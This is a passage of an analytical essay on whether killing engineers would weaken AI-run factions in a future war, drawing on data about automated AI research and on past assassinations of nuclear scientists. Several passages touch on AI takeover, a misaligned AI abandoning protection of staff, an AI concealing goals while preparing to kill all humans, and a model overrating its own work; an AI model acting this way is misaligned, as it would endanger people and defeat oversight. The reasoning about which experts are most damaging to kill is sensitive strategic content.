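Once an attacker has nothing to gain from killing an engineer, even a small risk is reason enough not to do it. An attack could expose the agents or machines that carried it out, which the attacker might need later for a better target. It could also bring retaliation. Ukraine struck Yandex's data centres in response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, and a faction that killed a rival's engineers could likewise expect attacks on people it still needed.

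Killing an engineer also ends any chance of recruiting that person, but automation makes this a smaller loss because an attacker has little use for skills that AI can match. An engineer with no useful skills left could still have secrets to share, since many of OpenBrain's research secrets in *AI 2027* are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Killing that engineer would not take the secrets away from the faction, which still has its own records.

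The argument that killing engineers isn't worth the effort and risk is weakest if attacks become easy and hard to trace. An attacker would then have almost nothing to lose, so even the tiny gain from killing an engineer could be enough to motivate an attack.

### Being irrelevant is different from being safe

Engineers whom no faction needs could still die as bystanders, and those who work on site would face more risk if data centres and power plants became the main targets. *The News* reports that data centres have strong security on the ground but cannot fend off air strikes by a state, and that governments rank them below oil refineries and desalination plants when deciding what to defend. Maintenance workers would be the most exposed, while a programmer who no longer had a reason to visit the site would be safer than before.

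A faction would also have less reason to protect its engineers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for labour, taxes and soldiers. States that live off oil revenue depend on their citizens less and can more easily ignore them, and AI could have the same effect on a much larger scale. The paper is about citizens and governments, but its reasoning also fits a faction and its engineers. A faction that relied on 20 specialists would have a strong reason to pay for their guards, and that reason would disappear once AI could replace the specialists. Human leaders might keep paying out of loyalty or because the law required it, but a misaligned AI running the faction might not.

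Automation could also make wars more frequent. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, robots make countries more self-sufficient, so they trade less. Diplomacy through trade becomes less effective, and countries become better prepared for war. If automation halved an engineer's chance of dying in a given war but doubled the chance of war, the engineer would be in as much danger as before.

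Fewer people might be able to refuse an order to attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that soldiers and police can question or disobey orders, and that automating their work weakens this check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armies will want to replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI. It suggests that countries might benefit from insisting that their adversaries keep people in control of their weapons, because fully autonomous systems might pursue military goals without compassion. An AI faction that used such systems could bomb an occupied building without any person's agreement.

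Finally, an attacker might still target engineers who had become irrelevant, because it acts on what it believes they are worth, and their real value may be hard to see from outside. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research and many robots are at work, but it is unclear how irreplaceable the few remaining people are. In *AI 2027*, some of OpenBrain's staff do not realise that they have stopped being useful. A rival that saw them arrive at the office every day could easily make the same mistake.

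### Engineers as a reserve

Engineers could become valuable again if an attack disabled the AI systems that had replaced them. By Restrepo's formula, if an enemy destroyed 95,000 of the faction's 100,000 chips, the 20 specialists would still do as much work as 4,000 chips, almost half of the faction's remaining output. Losing one specialist would then reduce that output by 2.2 percent, more than ten times the percentage before the attack.

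That calculation assumes the specialists can work without chips, but AI researchers need chips for experiments. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its compute to run 250,000 AI workers and 25 percent for experiments. If it lost 90 percent of its compute, it could still run all those workers but would have only 4 percent of the original total left for experiments and everything else. More human researchers would not help, because they would be waiting for the same chips. Human researchers would matter as a reserve only if the faction had lost nearly all its compute, or if it still had chips but no usable copy of the weights.

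The reserve would be more useful for repairs. After a strike on power lines or cooling systems, people who could fix them might bring the AI systems back. Cotra describes an extreme case in which people still run the power plants and then all die. The AI systems might struggle to build robots fast enough to maintain the grid, though she allows that they could find a creative way around this.

A reserve of engineers also has to stay in practice. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may lose the detailed understanding they get from hands-on work, and this concern applies even more to people who have not done the job for years. Keeping them ready would take money and some compute, and a faction might prefer to use both to store another copy of its weights far away. But a faction that did keep a reserve would again have a reason to protect its engineers, and its rival would have a reason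 to attack them, at least as part of a larger strike on compute or power.

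## What AI systems still need people for

Attacking an engineer weakens a faction only while it needs that person for something no AI system can do or is allowed to do. People at the leading AI companies still choose research problems, judge the results and step in when AI agents go wrong, although their share of the work shrank quickly during 2026. AI systems also depend on people for almost everything physical, including electricity, repairs and new chips. AI research will therefore probably stop needing people well before power plants and chip factories do, and the people factions still need then will mostly not be researchers.

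### How much of the research AI systems do

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development its model, Claude, performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

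Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude was a collaborator under close direction on roughly two-thirds of it. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic based the index on internal records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. The company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that no standard method exists for such measurements. A model that overrated its own contribution would push the index up. This is unlikely to account for the whole rise since February, but it is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure.

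OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers roughly the same months with different measures. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, its agents' combined running time was less than the total time its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

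An agent can run all night and produce nothing useful, so in addition to measuring running time, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once in over half of the successes. This figure excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, where agents may have needed even more help.

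People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This is the work of research leads and keyholders. Programmers' work has moved to AI agents much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI system gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the test was too easy to show which systems were best.

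AI systems may be catching up on judgement as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison between Claude and human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50 percent of the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time. That is a clear advantage, but a faction that lost its human research leads would still lose their judgement in the cases where they knew better. Everyday research decisions are also more common and easier to compare than choices about what to train next.

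AI systems still have weaknesses besides judgement. In company reports reviewed by Cunningham and colleagues, they generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people had between 8 and 40 hours, but they seldom solved complex debugging problems. One study of four attempts at autonomous research found weaknesses in both taste and execution. The hardest people to replace may therefore include an engineer who can work out why a huge training run keeps failing, as well as the person who decided to start it.

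The newest outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and it had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for the assessment. The newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises the findings. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing the research. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe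 from them was low.

METR also saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further. If that is right, research at Anthropic does not yet depend on a few irreplaceable people. Outsiders can't check this, though, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redaction also gives engineers a little protection, because an enemy could use the analysis to work out whose loss would slow the research.

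*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that almost all of it comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR's access to Anthropic provides better evidence, but only about one company. Companies that sell AI also have a commercial reason to publish figures that make their AI look useful.

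### Faster research with the same people

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, a 15 percent gain in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, comes from multiplying three quantities. Progress accelerates by itself if

r × p × c > 1.

Here r is the percentage by which AI training methods eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1 percent. The researchers put r at about 1, because effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The quantity p is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and c measures how much the index rises as training methods become more efficient. The researchers estimate c at 6.5, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. So p has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. At that level, one extra point raises research effort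 by 15 percent, training methods end up about 15 percent more efficient, and the index rises by another point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual value at 9 percent, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, and growth of 9 percent per point over that range gives a factor of about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the effect. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over the same 16 points would be about 4 percent per point.

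METR's finding that progress has doubled in speed is consistent with these estimates. AI can double the pace of research and still be too weak to keep accelerating it unless the company also adds people or chips. The two results are not fully independent, since Tom Cunningham, who led the work on the model, is at METR.

Crossing the threshold would not make engineers dispensable. The model calculates whether progress would accelerate with a fixed number of researchers, so its results don't show that progress would continue with fewer. A faction could be well above 15 percent and still rely on 20 specialists to check every important result, and its research might stall if it lost them.

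### What the totals leave out

The share of research that AI leads does not show how much losing one engineer would hurt a faction. Imagine two companies where AI leads 26 percent of the research. At one, 20 people supervise the AI-led work, and any of them could take over from any other. If one dies, the remaining 19 each supervise about 5 percent more. At the other, a single person supervises all of it, and nobody else can tell its good results from its bad ones. If that person dies, about a quarter of the company's research has no competent supervisor.

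Counting work in hours also misses how much other work depends on each task. Choosing which of two designs to train may take an afternoon and determine what a data centre does for the next three months, but it would count the same as an afternoon spent tidying code.

OpenAI's data on planning have a similar problem, because the amount of text agents write about planning is a poor measure of how many decisions they make. The company sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text, which fits its statement that people set the priorities. But plans are short. If an agent wrote a one-page plan and then 10,000 lines of code to carry it out, planning would be a tiny share of its output even if it had made every important decision.

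The figures on interventions are more useful because they count the times an agent succeeded only with human help. However, they do not distinguish help that any colleague could have given from help that only one person could. Almost anyone on the team can correct an agent that misreads an instruction, but if the agent misunderstands a fault in a system that one engineer built years ago, the team might need weeks to find the answer without that engineer.

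The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic because Claude produces so much code. But many people can review code, just as many could do the work of AT&T's telephone operators, so losing one reviewer would hardly matter.

People don't become valuable targets just because few others do the same job. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated system selects roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and only about 50 cases a week go to humans. A very small team could handle those cases, but if it disappeared, the agents could keep working unless the company's rules required them to stop.

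Automation may be spreading some specialist knowledge. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Staff say coding agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's internal systems, and researchers now ask for help less often in one of the main technical support channels. If an agent can answer a question that used to need a particular engineer, losing that engineer does less damage, and a successor can learn the job faster. The evidence is partly anecdotal, and the agents probably took over the easy questions first.

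If a project stalled because its only expert had died, a faction could also move its chips to other work while it looked for a replacement. OpenAI made a similar shift in August, after it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. A faction that did this would still lose something, because the next-best project is presumably worth less than the one that stalled.

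Chan and colleagues suggested compute budgets as a rough guide to how much individual researchers differ in performance. OpenAI's data show that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, roughly twelve times as much. A small group may therefore be directing a large share of the agents. However, OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers, so part of the gap comes from differences between jobs. Someone who runs dozens of agents on routine experiments may also be easy to replace.

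Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers replied that doubling the researchers would add little progress, losing an average researcher would slow the work very little. They mention one attempt to use price differences to estimate how well compute can substitute for research labour, but its results were inconclusive.

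### Self-sufficient AI

A faction whose research no longer needed people would still need electricity, buildings and chips. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, with their physical infrastructure, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. These systems would have to maintain the power grid and the data centres. To keep growing, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power sources.

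AI systems able to do all this would still need people until they were deployed, with robots already running the mines and power plants. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay deployment within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. She argues that companies there are keen to automate and face little regulation.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

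Much of the disagreement is about robots. Six years before the debate, Lee visited Starship and saw its small robots delivering lunch on a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits held them back. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or more affordable, easily repaired robots.

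Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. She thinks these are not very useful mainly because the AI that controls them is not good enough, so better AI would make the existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have a dense array of touch sensors and very fine control, and human bodies work for decades and heal small injuries.

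Cotra also asks whether it would be right to extrapolate if robot production clearly doubled every year. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, ten years of doubling would produce about 10 million in total. That could be enough, since Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. But Lee worries about robots that break down after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. If each of the roughly 5.1 million robots made in the tenth year lasted a week and nobody could repair them, fewer than 100,000 would be working at any one time. Whether ten years is enough therefore depends on repairs as much as on production.

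Lee's examples come from peacetime businesses, which have to make a profit and satisfy regulators. A faction at war might accept robots that cost far more than human workers, because it would no longer have to protect the workers. That could make it self-sufficient sooner, although spending more wouldn't solve the engineering problems, and the war could interrupt the supply of parts.

Cotra raises the possibility that, instead of relying on humanoid robots, AI systems far more intelligent than people could develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it might take decades. A faction with such machines could skip much of the supply chain that depends on human technicians today.

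### A thousand people or tens of millions

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra expects weaker ones to matter more for policy. She asks how many people a given population of AI systems needs, and whether those people need specialist skills or can just follow the AI's instructions. In her example, an AI population depends on a thousand people for unskilled physical work, while millions of robots do everything else. The people wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI tells them what to do.

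Lee agrees that an AI-directed human workforce would become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people would refuse to take part. But he thinks it would need tens of millions of people, not a thousand, partly because the work is spread across so many places. Even if robots did 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there for the last 1 percent. People would also have to log forests, climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables.

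The number of people needed might not fall even as machines take over most of each job. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job, hire people for the rest and then expand production. If machines did 99 percent of the work in an industry and production grew a hundredfold, the industry would need as many people as before.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also depend on tens of millions of people. She and Lee roughly agree about the present but disagree about how quickly the number will fall. She would like somebody to map the whole process of producing and running AI, record what people and robots do at each step, and track how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. This map would help settle how much AI depends on people, but the most detailed version would pose the same danger as a published list of research bottlenecks.

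Cotra, whose main concern is AI takeover, notes that once AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of willing or coerced helpers could be enough to sustain them. In a war between factions, the time it takes to train a replacement also matters. If one of the thousand workers with earpieces died, the faction would lose 0.1 percent of its human workforce until somebody else put on the earpiece, perhaps the same day. Losing all thousand at once would be much more serious, and could happen if they lived in one compound. If Lee is right that the work is spread across the world, no single attack could cause such a loss.

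### Know-how in chip factories

AI systems may depend on hard-to-replace people for longer in chip making than in any other field. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know very specific things, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and much of this knowledge is tacit.

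AI Impacts had used the same dependence to argue that an AI system that suddenly killed all humans would probably doom itself. The AI might believe it could make chips and run a power grid, but it could be confident only after practising. People would notice an AI running a semiconductor factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. A reader objected that AI Impacts had made no effort to look at the problem as the AI would, and so had overlooked obvious partial solutions.

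Secrecy matters less in a war between factions, because a faction's human members might want its AI to learn chip making. The AI could practise openly in a working factory, where specialists could correct its mistakes. Human specialists would then lose their value sooner than if the AI had to learn in secret.

Cotra gives two reasons why AI could overcome the shortage of tacit knowledge. First, companies would profit from training AI on what the Taiwanese technicians do, since demand for AI chips exceeds what TSMC, the main manufacturer, can supply. Second, AI systems might learn well enough to read the textbooks, do a task badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automating the technicians would be very profitable, because he isn't sure that a factory would run much faster without them. But he agrees that more factories would be profitable, and that America may be unable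 to build them because Taiwanese expertise is hard to pass on. That would be a strong reason to teach the expertise to AI.

Clara Collier, who interviewed them, pointed out that the incentive is weaker further up the supply chain. A company that makes one obscure chemical or valve may see little reason to train AI on its work. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs eventually. Until then, the last specialists AI systems can't replace could be at small, little-known suppliers.

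The longer existing chips last, the later a loss in chip making would hurt. AI Impacts estimates that AI processors last five to seven years, and most of those in use are much newer than that. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, which implies that half of it is less than seven months old and three-quarters is less than fourteen months old. If all chip making stopped and every chip lasted exactly five years, three-quarters of today's capacity would still be running almost four years later, or just under two years later if chips lasted only three years. Existing systems would therefore not shut down soon, even if the AI Impacts estimate is much too high.

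A faction in a war also has to keep up with its rival. If one faction's chip supply stopped while the other's capacity kept doubling every seven months, the first would fall behind years before its chips wore out. It could make up some of the difference with better software. Cotra notes that AI systems could shrink themselves into smaller models to fit more copies on the same hardware, until they ran out of such improvements. While that lasted, the faction would depend more heavily on whoever did its software research, whether people or AI.

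### From a few researchers to many technicians

If research is automated before the physical work is, a faction will need a huge number of technicians, miners, drivers and electricians instead of a fairly small group of researchers. Most of these workers will be poor targets individually, because they will be scattered, many will have colleagues who can do the same job, and AI instructions will make newcomers easier to train.

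Losing a specialist can reduce a factory's output far more than losing another worker. For example, a factory that makes 10,000 chips a week might employ 500 technicians with similar skills. If one of them dies and the factory takes a week to hire a replacement, it loses about 0.2 percent of that week's output, or 20 chips. The factory might also have one specialist who knows how to keep an unreliable machine from ruining the wafers. Without that person, output falls by 20 percent for ten weeks while colleagues work out the settings again, and the factory loses 20,000 chips, a thousand times as many.

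Most of that difference would disappear if the factory had recorded what the specialist did. With good records, an AI system might find the right settings in two days. The factory would then lose about 570 chips, which is still more than if it lost an ordinary technician but hardly enough to affect a war. Recording know-how would therefore protect a factory's specialists as well as its production, though specialists might object because it would also make them easier to dismiss.

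The specialists most at risk would be those whose knowledge is rare, unwritten and useful to only one side. More specialists would fit this description as the factions stopped sharing suppliers, and a new factory would probably have fewer experienced people than an established one. A faction that built its own chip industry to become independent of its rival could therefore make a few engineers more valuable targets, at least until others had learned the work.

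No one may know when the last specialists stop mattering. Cotra expects uncertainty about the few remaining people, and the faction itself would face it as well as its enemies. If an engineer steps in once a month to fix something the AI missed, the AI might otherwise have found the fault a day later, or never. A faction could find out by having the AI run the factory without the engineer for a while. If production held up, the engineer would be replaceable, at least for the kinds of fault that occurred during that time.

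A rival would have even less information, because part of the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic comes from models the company has not released. According to thezvi, adding recent internal models raised an estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. A rival that judged Anthropic only by its public models would underestimate how much of the research AI could do.

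## What past attacks on scientists achieved

Even if a faction depends on a few engineers, a rival gains little by attacking them unless the faction recovers slowly. The closest precedents are attacks by states on scientists who worked on nuclear weapons and rockets. These attacks appear to have delayed programmes by a few weeks to a few years, and the people who have studied them most closely doubt that killing experts is enough to end a programme. Studies of researchers who died or lost their posts for other reasons measure the damage more reliably, but most of those researchers were not working on secret wartime projects.

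### Nuclear scientists as targets since 1944

The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases of "scientist targeting" between 1944 and 2025. In *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, they count a case if a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to stop an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. They attribute the cases to the United States, Israel, Britain and the Soviet Union, with the United States and Israel allegedly carrying out the most attacks. The targets worked on nine national nuclear programmes, and since 1950 they have most often worked for Egypt, Iran or Iraq.

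The definition is broad, so the total is not a count of deaths. In an earlier talk at the University of Notre Dame, Whitlark identified 48 killings. According to the university's security centre, NDISC, she said that 48 is a small number if killing scientists works and a large one if it doesn't. The count doesn't show whether it works, because a state that wants to stop a nuclear programme can also use sanctions, diplomacy, cyberattacks or military force.

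Capturing or threatening scientists serves different purposes from killing them. During the Second World War, Allied and Soviet forces raced to capture German scientists, to weaken Hitler's bomb project and to use the scientists' expertise at home. In 1980, Israeli intelligence allegedly attacked an Italian engineer's property to warn other Europeans against working on Iraq's nuclear project. The effect on everyone who heard about the attack may have mattered more than the engineer's own contribution to the project.

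Jordan and Whitlark conclude that removing experts may delay a nuclear programme but is unlikely to destroy it, and could make the country want nuclear weapons more. Iran may have thousands of other scientists. The dead can also become martyrs, and a government that gains public support this way may put more effort into the programme.

After attacks had killed or injured five people connected with Iran's nuclear programme, Tobey (2012) wrote in *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets* that he thought such attacks could at best achieve a delay and some deniability for the attacker. He warned that they also risked retaliation, made a diplomatic solution less likely and made international inspectors' work more difficult. He argued that states attack scientists anyway out of desperation, because they see a threat to their existence and no military or diplomatic way to deal with it. In that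 situation, he expected legal and moral objections to carry little weight. His examples include an American plan to kidnap or kill a German atomic scientist in the Second World War.

If Tobey is right, attackers tend to act when a programme already looks close to success. The programmes they attack might then advance faster than others even if the attacks slowed them, so simply comparing the two groups would understate the attacks' effect. But Israel's campaign of June 2025 fits his explanation poorly, since Israel killed scientists and bombed nuclear sites at the same time. Jordan and Whitlark call that combination atypical. It also makes the effect of the killings harder to separate from that of the bombing, because both delayed the same programme.

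### Peenemünde, 1943

A British raid a year before Jordan and Whitlark's data begin raises the same difficulty. On the night of 17 August 1943, the Royal Air Force bombed Peenemünde, the research centre on the Baltic coast where Germany was developing the V-2 ballistic missile. The raid's three targets were the factory, the development works and the housing estate where the scientists and engineers lived.

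The 1943 raid on Peenemünde killed Walter Thiel, who led development of the V-2's engine, but most of the other leading engineers survived. Many of the bombs fell on a camp for forced labourers, who made up most of the roughly 700 dead. Estimates of the delay to the V-2 usually range from about four weeks to two months. Nobody can say how much of the delay Thiel's death caused, because the raid also damaged buildings and helped persuade the Germans to move production underground.

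The attack on the housing probably achieved less because it came late. The V-2 first flew successfully in October 1942, so by the time Thiel died, his team had turned much of what he knew into a working engine. Killing him three years earlier might have set the programme back much further.

### Iran before 2025

The longest series of attacks on scientists in a single programme took place in Iran. One nuclear scientist died in January 2007, and attacks killed four more between January 2010 and January 2012. After a leading Iranian scientist was killed in November 2020, the online magazine Responsible Statecraft published *Iran's nuclear advances went on, even as its scientists were picked off*, which compares International Atomic Energy Agency reports from before and after the earlier deaths.

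| Date of report | Low-enriched uranium produced | Centrifuges for enriching it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | none | no significant number |
| November 2009 | 1,763 kg | 3,936 in use, 4,756 being installed |
| May 2015 | 15,968.5 kg | more than 19,000 |

According to the magazine, the killings of 2010 to 2012 slowed Iran's progress little, if at all, because the science had become homegrown and many people were ready to take over from a dead leader.

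The figures are compatible with a large effect, though. If Iran would have produced 20,000 kilograms by 2015 without the killings, they reduced its output by a fifth, and the table would look the same. A computer worm also destroyed at least 1,000 centrifuges in 2010, so even a visible slowdown could have come from the worm, the killings or both.

Uranium production may also be the wrong measure of what the attacks achieved. A bomb needs enriched uranium and a working design, and different people provide them. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, describes two of the scientists who died in 2010 as leaders of Iran's nuclear weapons effort in the early 2000s. Their deaths could have set back the design without reducing centrifuge output.

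The Institute agrees that Iran could cope with the early losses, which *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* (2025) calls disruptive in the short term but manageable in the long term. The Institute counts six deaths before June 2025, while Jordan and Whitlark count ten since 2007, so the experts disagree even on how many attacks there were.

### The attacks of June 2025

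The Institute argues that the attacks in June 2025, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, were different. The Israeli military named eleven nuclear scientists it had killed, whose average age was 60. Nine of them had worked on the weapons effort that officially ended in 2003 or 2004, and all eleven had links to SPND, the organisation that Western governments regard as its successor. At least six had been senior managers at SPND.

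Six of the eleven knew about explosives, for example, and at least three about computer simulation, so Israel had killed some of the people who might have covered for one another. This can do more damage than the same number of deaths spread over many years. In the earlier example of a largely automated AI project, losing one of the 20 specialists slows the work by 4.5 percent. Losing ten at once would extend it from 5.9 weeks to 10.9, a slowdown of 85 percent, which is almost twice the total for ten separate losses. If the losses came one at a time and the faction could train a replacement after each, it would never face the larger slowdown.

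Israel also destroyed records, including a copy of the archive on Iran's weapons work. The Institute argues that people can forget, lose or suppress knowledge, despite the common phrase that it cannot be destroyed. Because people in the programme were so worried about leaks, the Institute thinks only a few of them are likely to have known how all the parts fitted together. In *X space on Iran December 2025*, a recorded discussion, the Institute again described the programme as relatively small, with much of its information in people's heads.

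This is an inference about a secret programme, and some of the Institute's evidence points the other way. It quotes minutes from 2003 in which two senior scientists urged colleagues to document all the work done so far, and one also wanted to keep the best staff. Iran evidently wrote a great deal down. According to *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, by Padovan, Israeli agents removed 110,000 documents from a Tehran warehouse in 2018.

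Padovan doubts that documents can replace tacit knowledge. She cites the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who argued in 1995 that such knowledge is so important to weapons design that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" if designers stopped passing it on. A country that started again would then have to rediscover much of it. But losing the knowledge would require a long break in design work across a whole generation, and Padovan thinks Israel has not caused such a break and perhaps cannot.

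Iranian officials claimed that hundreds of nuclear scientists could replace the dead. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which had lost five of its staff, said more cautiously that others could fill their places but the gap would take time to close. More than a year later, *Iran’s nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026), an article by the Iranian state outlet PressTV, still maintained that force could not erase the country's scientific knowledge. Iranian officials have an obvious reason to play down the damage, and the Israeli military has a reason to present the people it killed as irreplaceable.

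Both sides could be partly right, because they may be talking about different kinds of expertise. *We'll Go No More Enriching*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative essay that favours continued pressure on Iran, reports an Israeli assessment that possibly fewer than forty people knew how to turn enriched uranium into a weapon. The essay later puts the number at perhaps a dozen, and gives no source for either figure. Hundreds of physicists could take over the teaching and much of the research without knowing what those few people knew.

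Estimates of how many died also differ. The Institute identified 19 people, including one scientist's wife and a prominent AI expert who may have died only because a building across from his home exploded. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* cites an Israeli ambassador's figure of at least 14 leading nuclear scientists. A later report put the total above 30.

### Signs of recovery in 2026

American intelligence provides the clearest estimate of the overall delay. In *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in May 2026, unnamed sources said that the estimated time Iran would need to produce a bomb rose from about three to six months before June 2025 to between nine months and a year afterwards. This increase of roughly six months covers everything the attackers did, including bombing all three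 enrichment plants known to be operating, so the killings alone presumably account for less.

The estimate had not changed by May 2026, even though Israel had killed more scientists in a second war that began on 28 February. The sources said this was partly because American strikes had concentrated on conventional military targets. Iran also still had its enriched uranium, as far as anyone knew.

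The Institute disagrees with the American estimate. Vilches Arguello (2026) summarises its reasons in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. Before June 2025, Iran had a high chance of building a weapon within six months. The Institute now considers the chance low even over one to two years, because the strikes destroyed equipment and killed people needed for the last stages of the work.

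Some of this disagreement may come from measuring different things. The Institute's head, David Albright, told Reuters that the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. A less experienced team might need the same time to build a device and be more likely to fail. If a team keeps trying until it succeeds, and every attempt takes equally long and has the same chance of success, then

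expected time to success = time per attempt ÷ chance of success.

An estimate of how soon Iran could finish a bomb might miss most of the damage that killing experts does, because their loss can make an attempt less likely to succeed without making it take longer. Suppose an attempt takes 12 months and has a 90 percent chance of success. The team then needs about 13 months on average. If losing its best people cuts the chance to 30 percent, the average rises to 40 months, although a single attempt still takes 12. The real increase would be smaller, because a team learns from its failures.

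Iran could also choose an easier design. In *Before winding down the war*, by Salem and Shalev (2026), the political scientist Nicole Grajewski argues that Iran has enough uranium and technical knowledge for a simplified bomb. She thought a rapid effort could theoretically take one to two years if the war stopped. Losing staff would also affect a crude bomb least, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's essay. The killings may therefore have done more to limit the kind of weapon Iran can build than to prevent it from building one.

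There are signs that the work resumed between the two wars. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Institute suspected that a site called Min Zadai was key to Iran's attempts to recover its weapons capabilities after June 2025. *Πόσες πυρηνικές εγκαταστάσεις του Ιράν καταστράφηκαν μέχρι στιγμής*, from the Greek outlet Newsbeast, reports that the Israeli military described a group of scientists working there on an essential part of a weapon. If that is correct, Iran had assembled a team again within about eight months. However, the claim comes from the side that bombed the site, and Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons.

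Iran had also prepared for losses. The Bosnian newspaper Avaz, relaying a report in The Telegraph, describes a programme organised in groups of two or three, with at least one deputy for every key scientist. Israeli sources feared that some survivors had already taken over from dead colleagues. Most of the survivors moved into guarded housing, and people with no connection to the programme took over their university teaching. Experts in hiding may keep working, but they have fewer chances to train the next generation.

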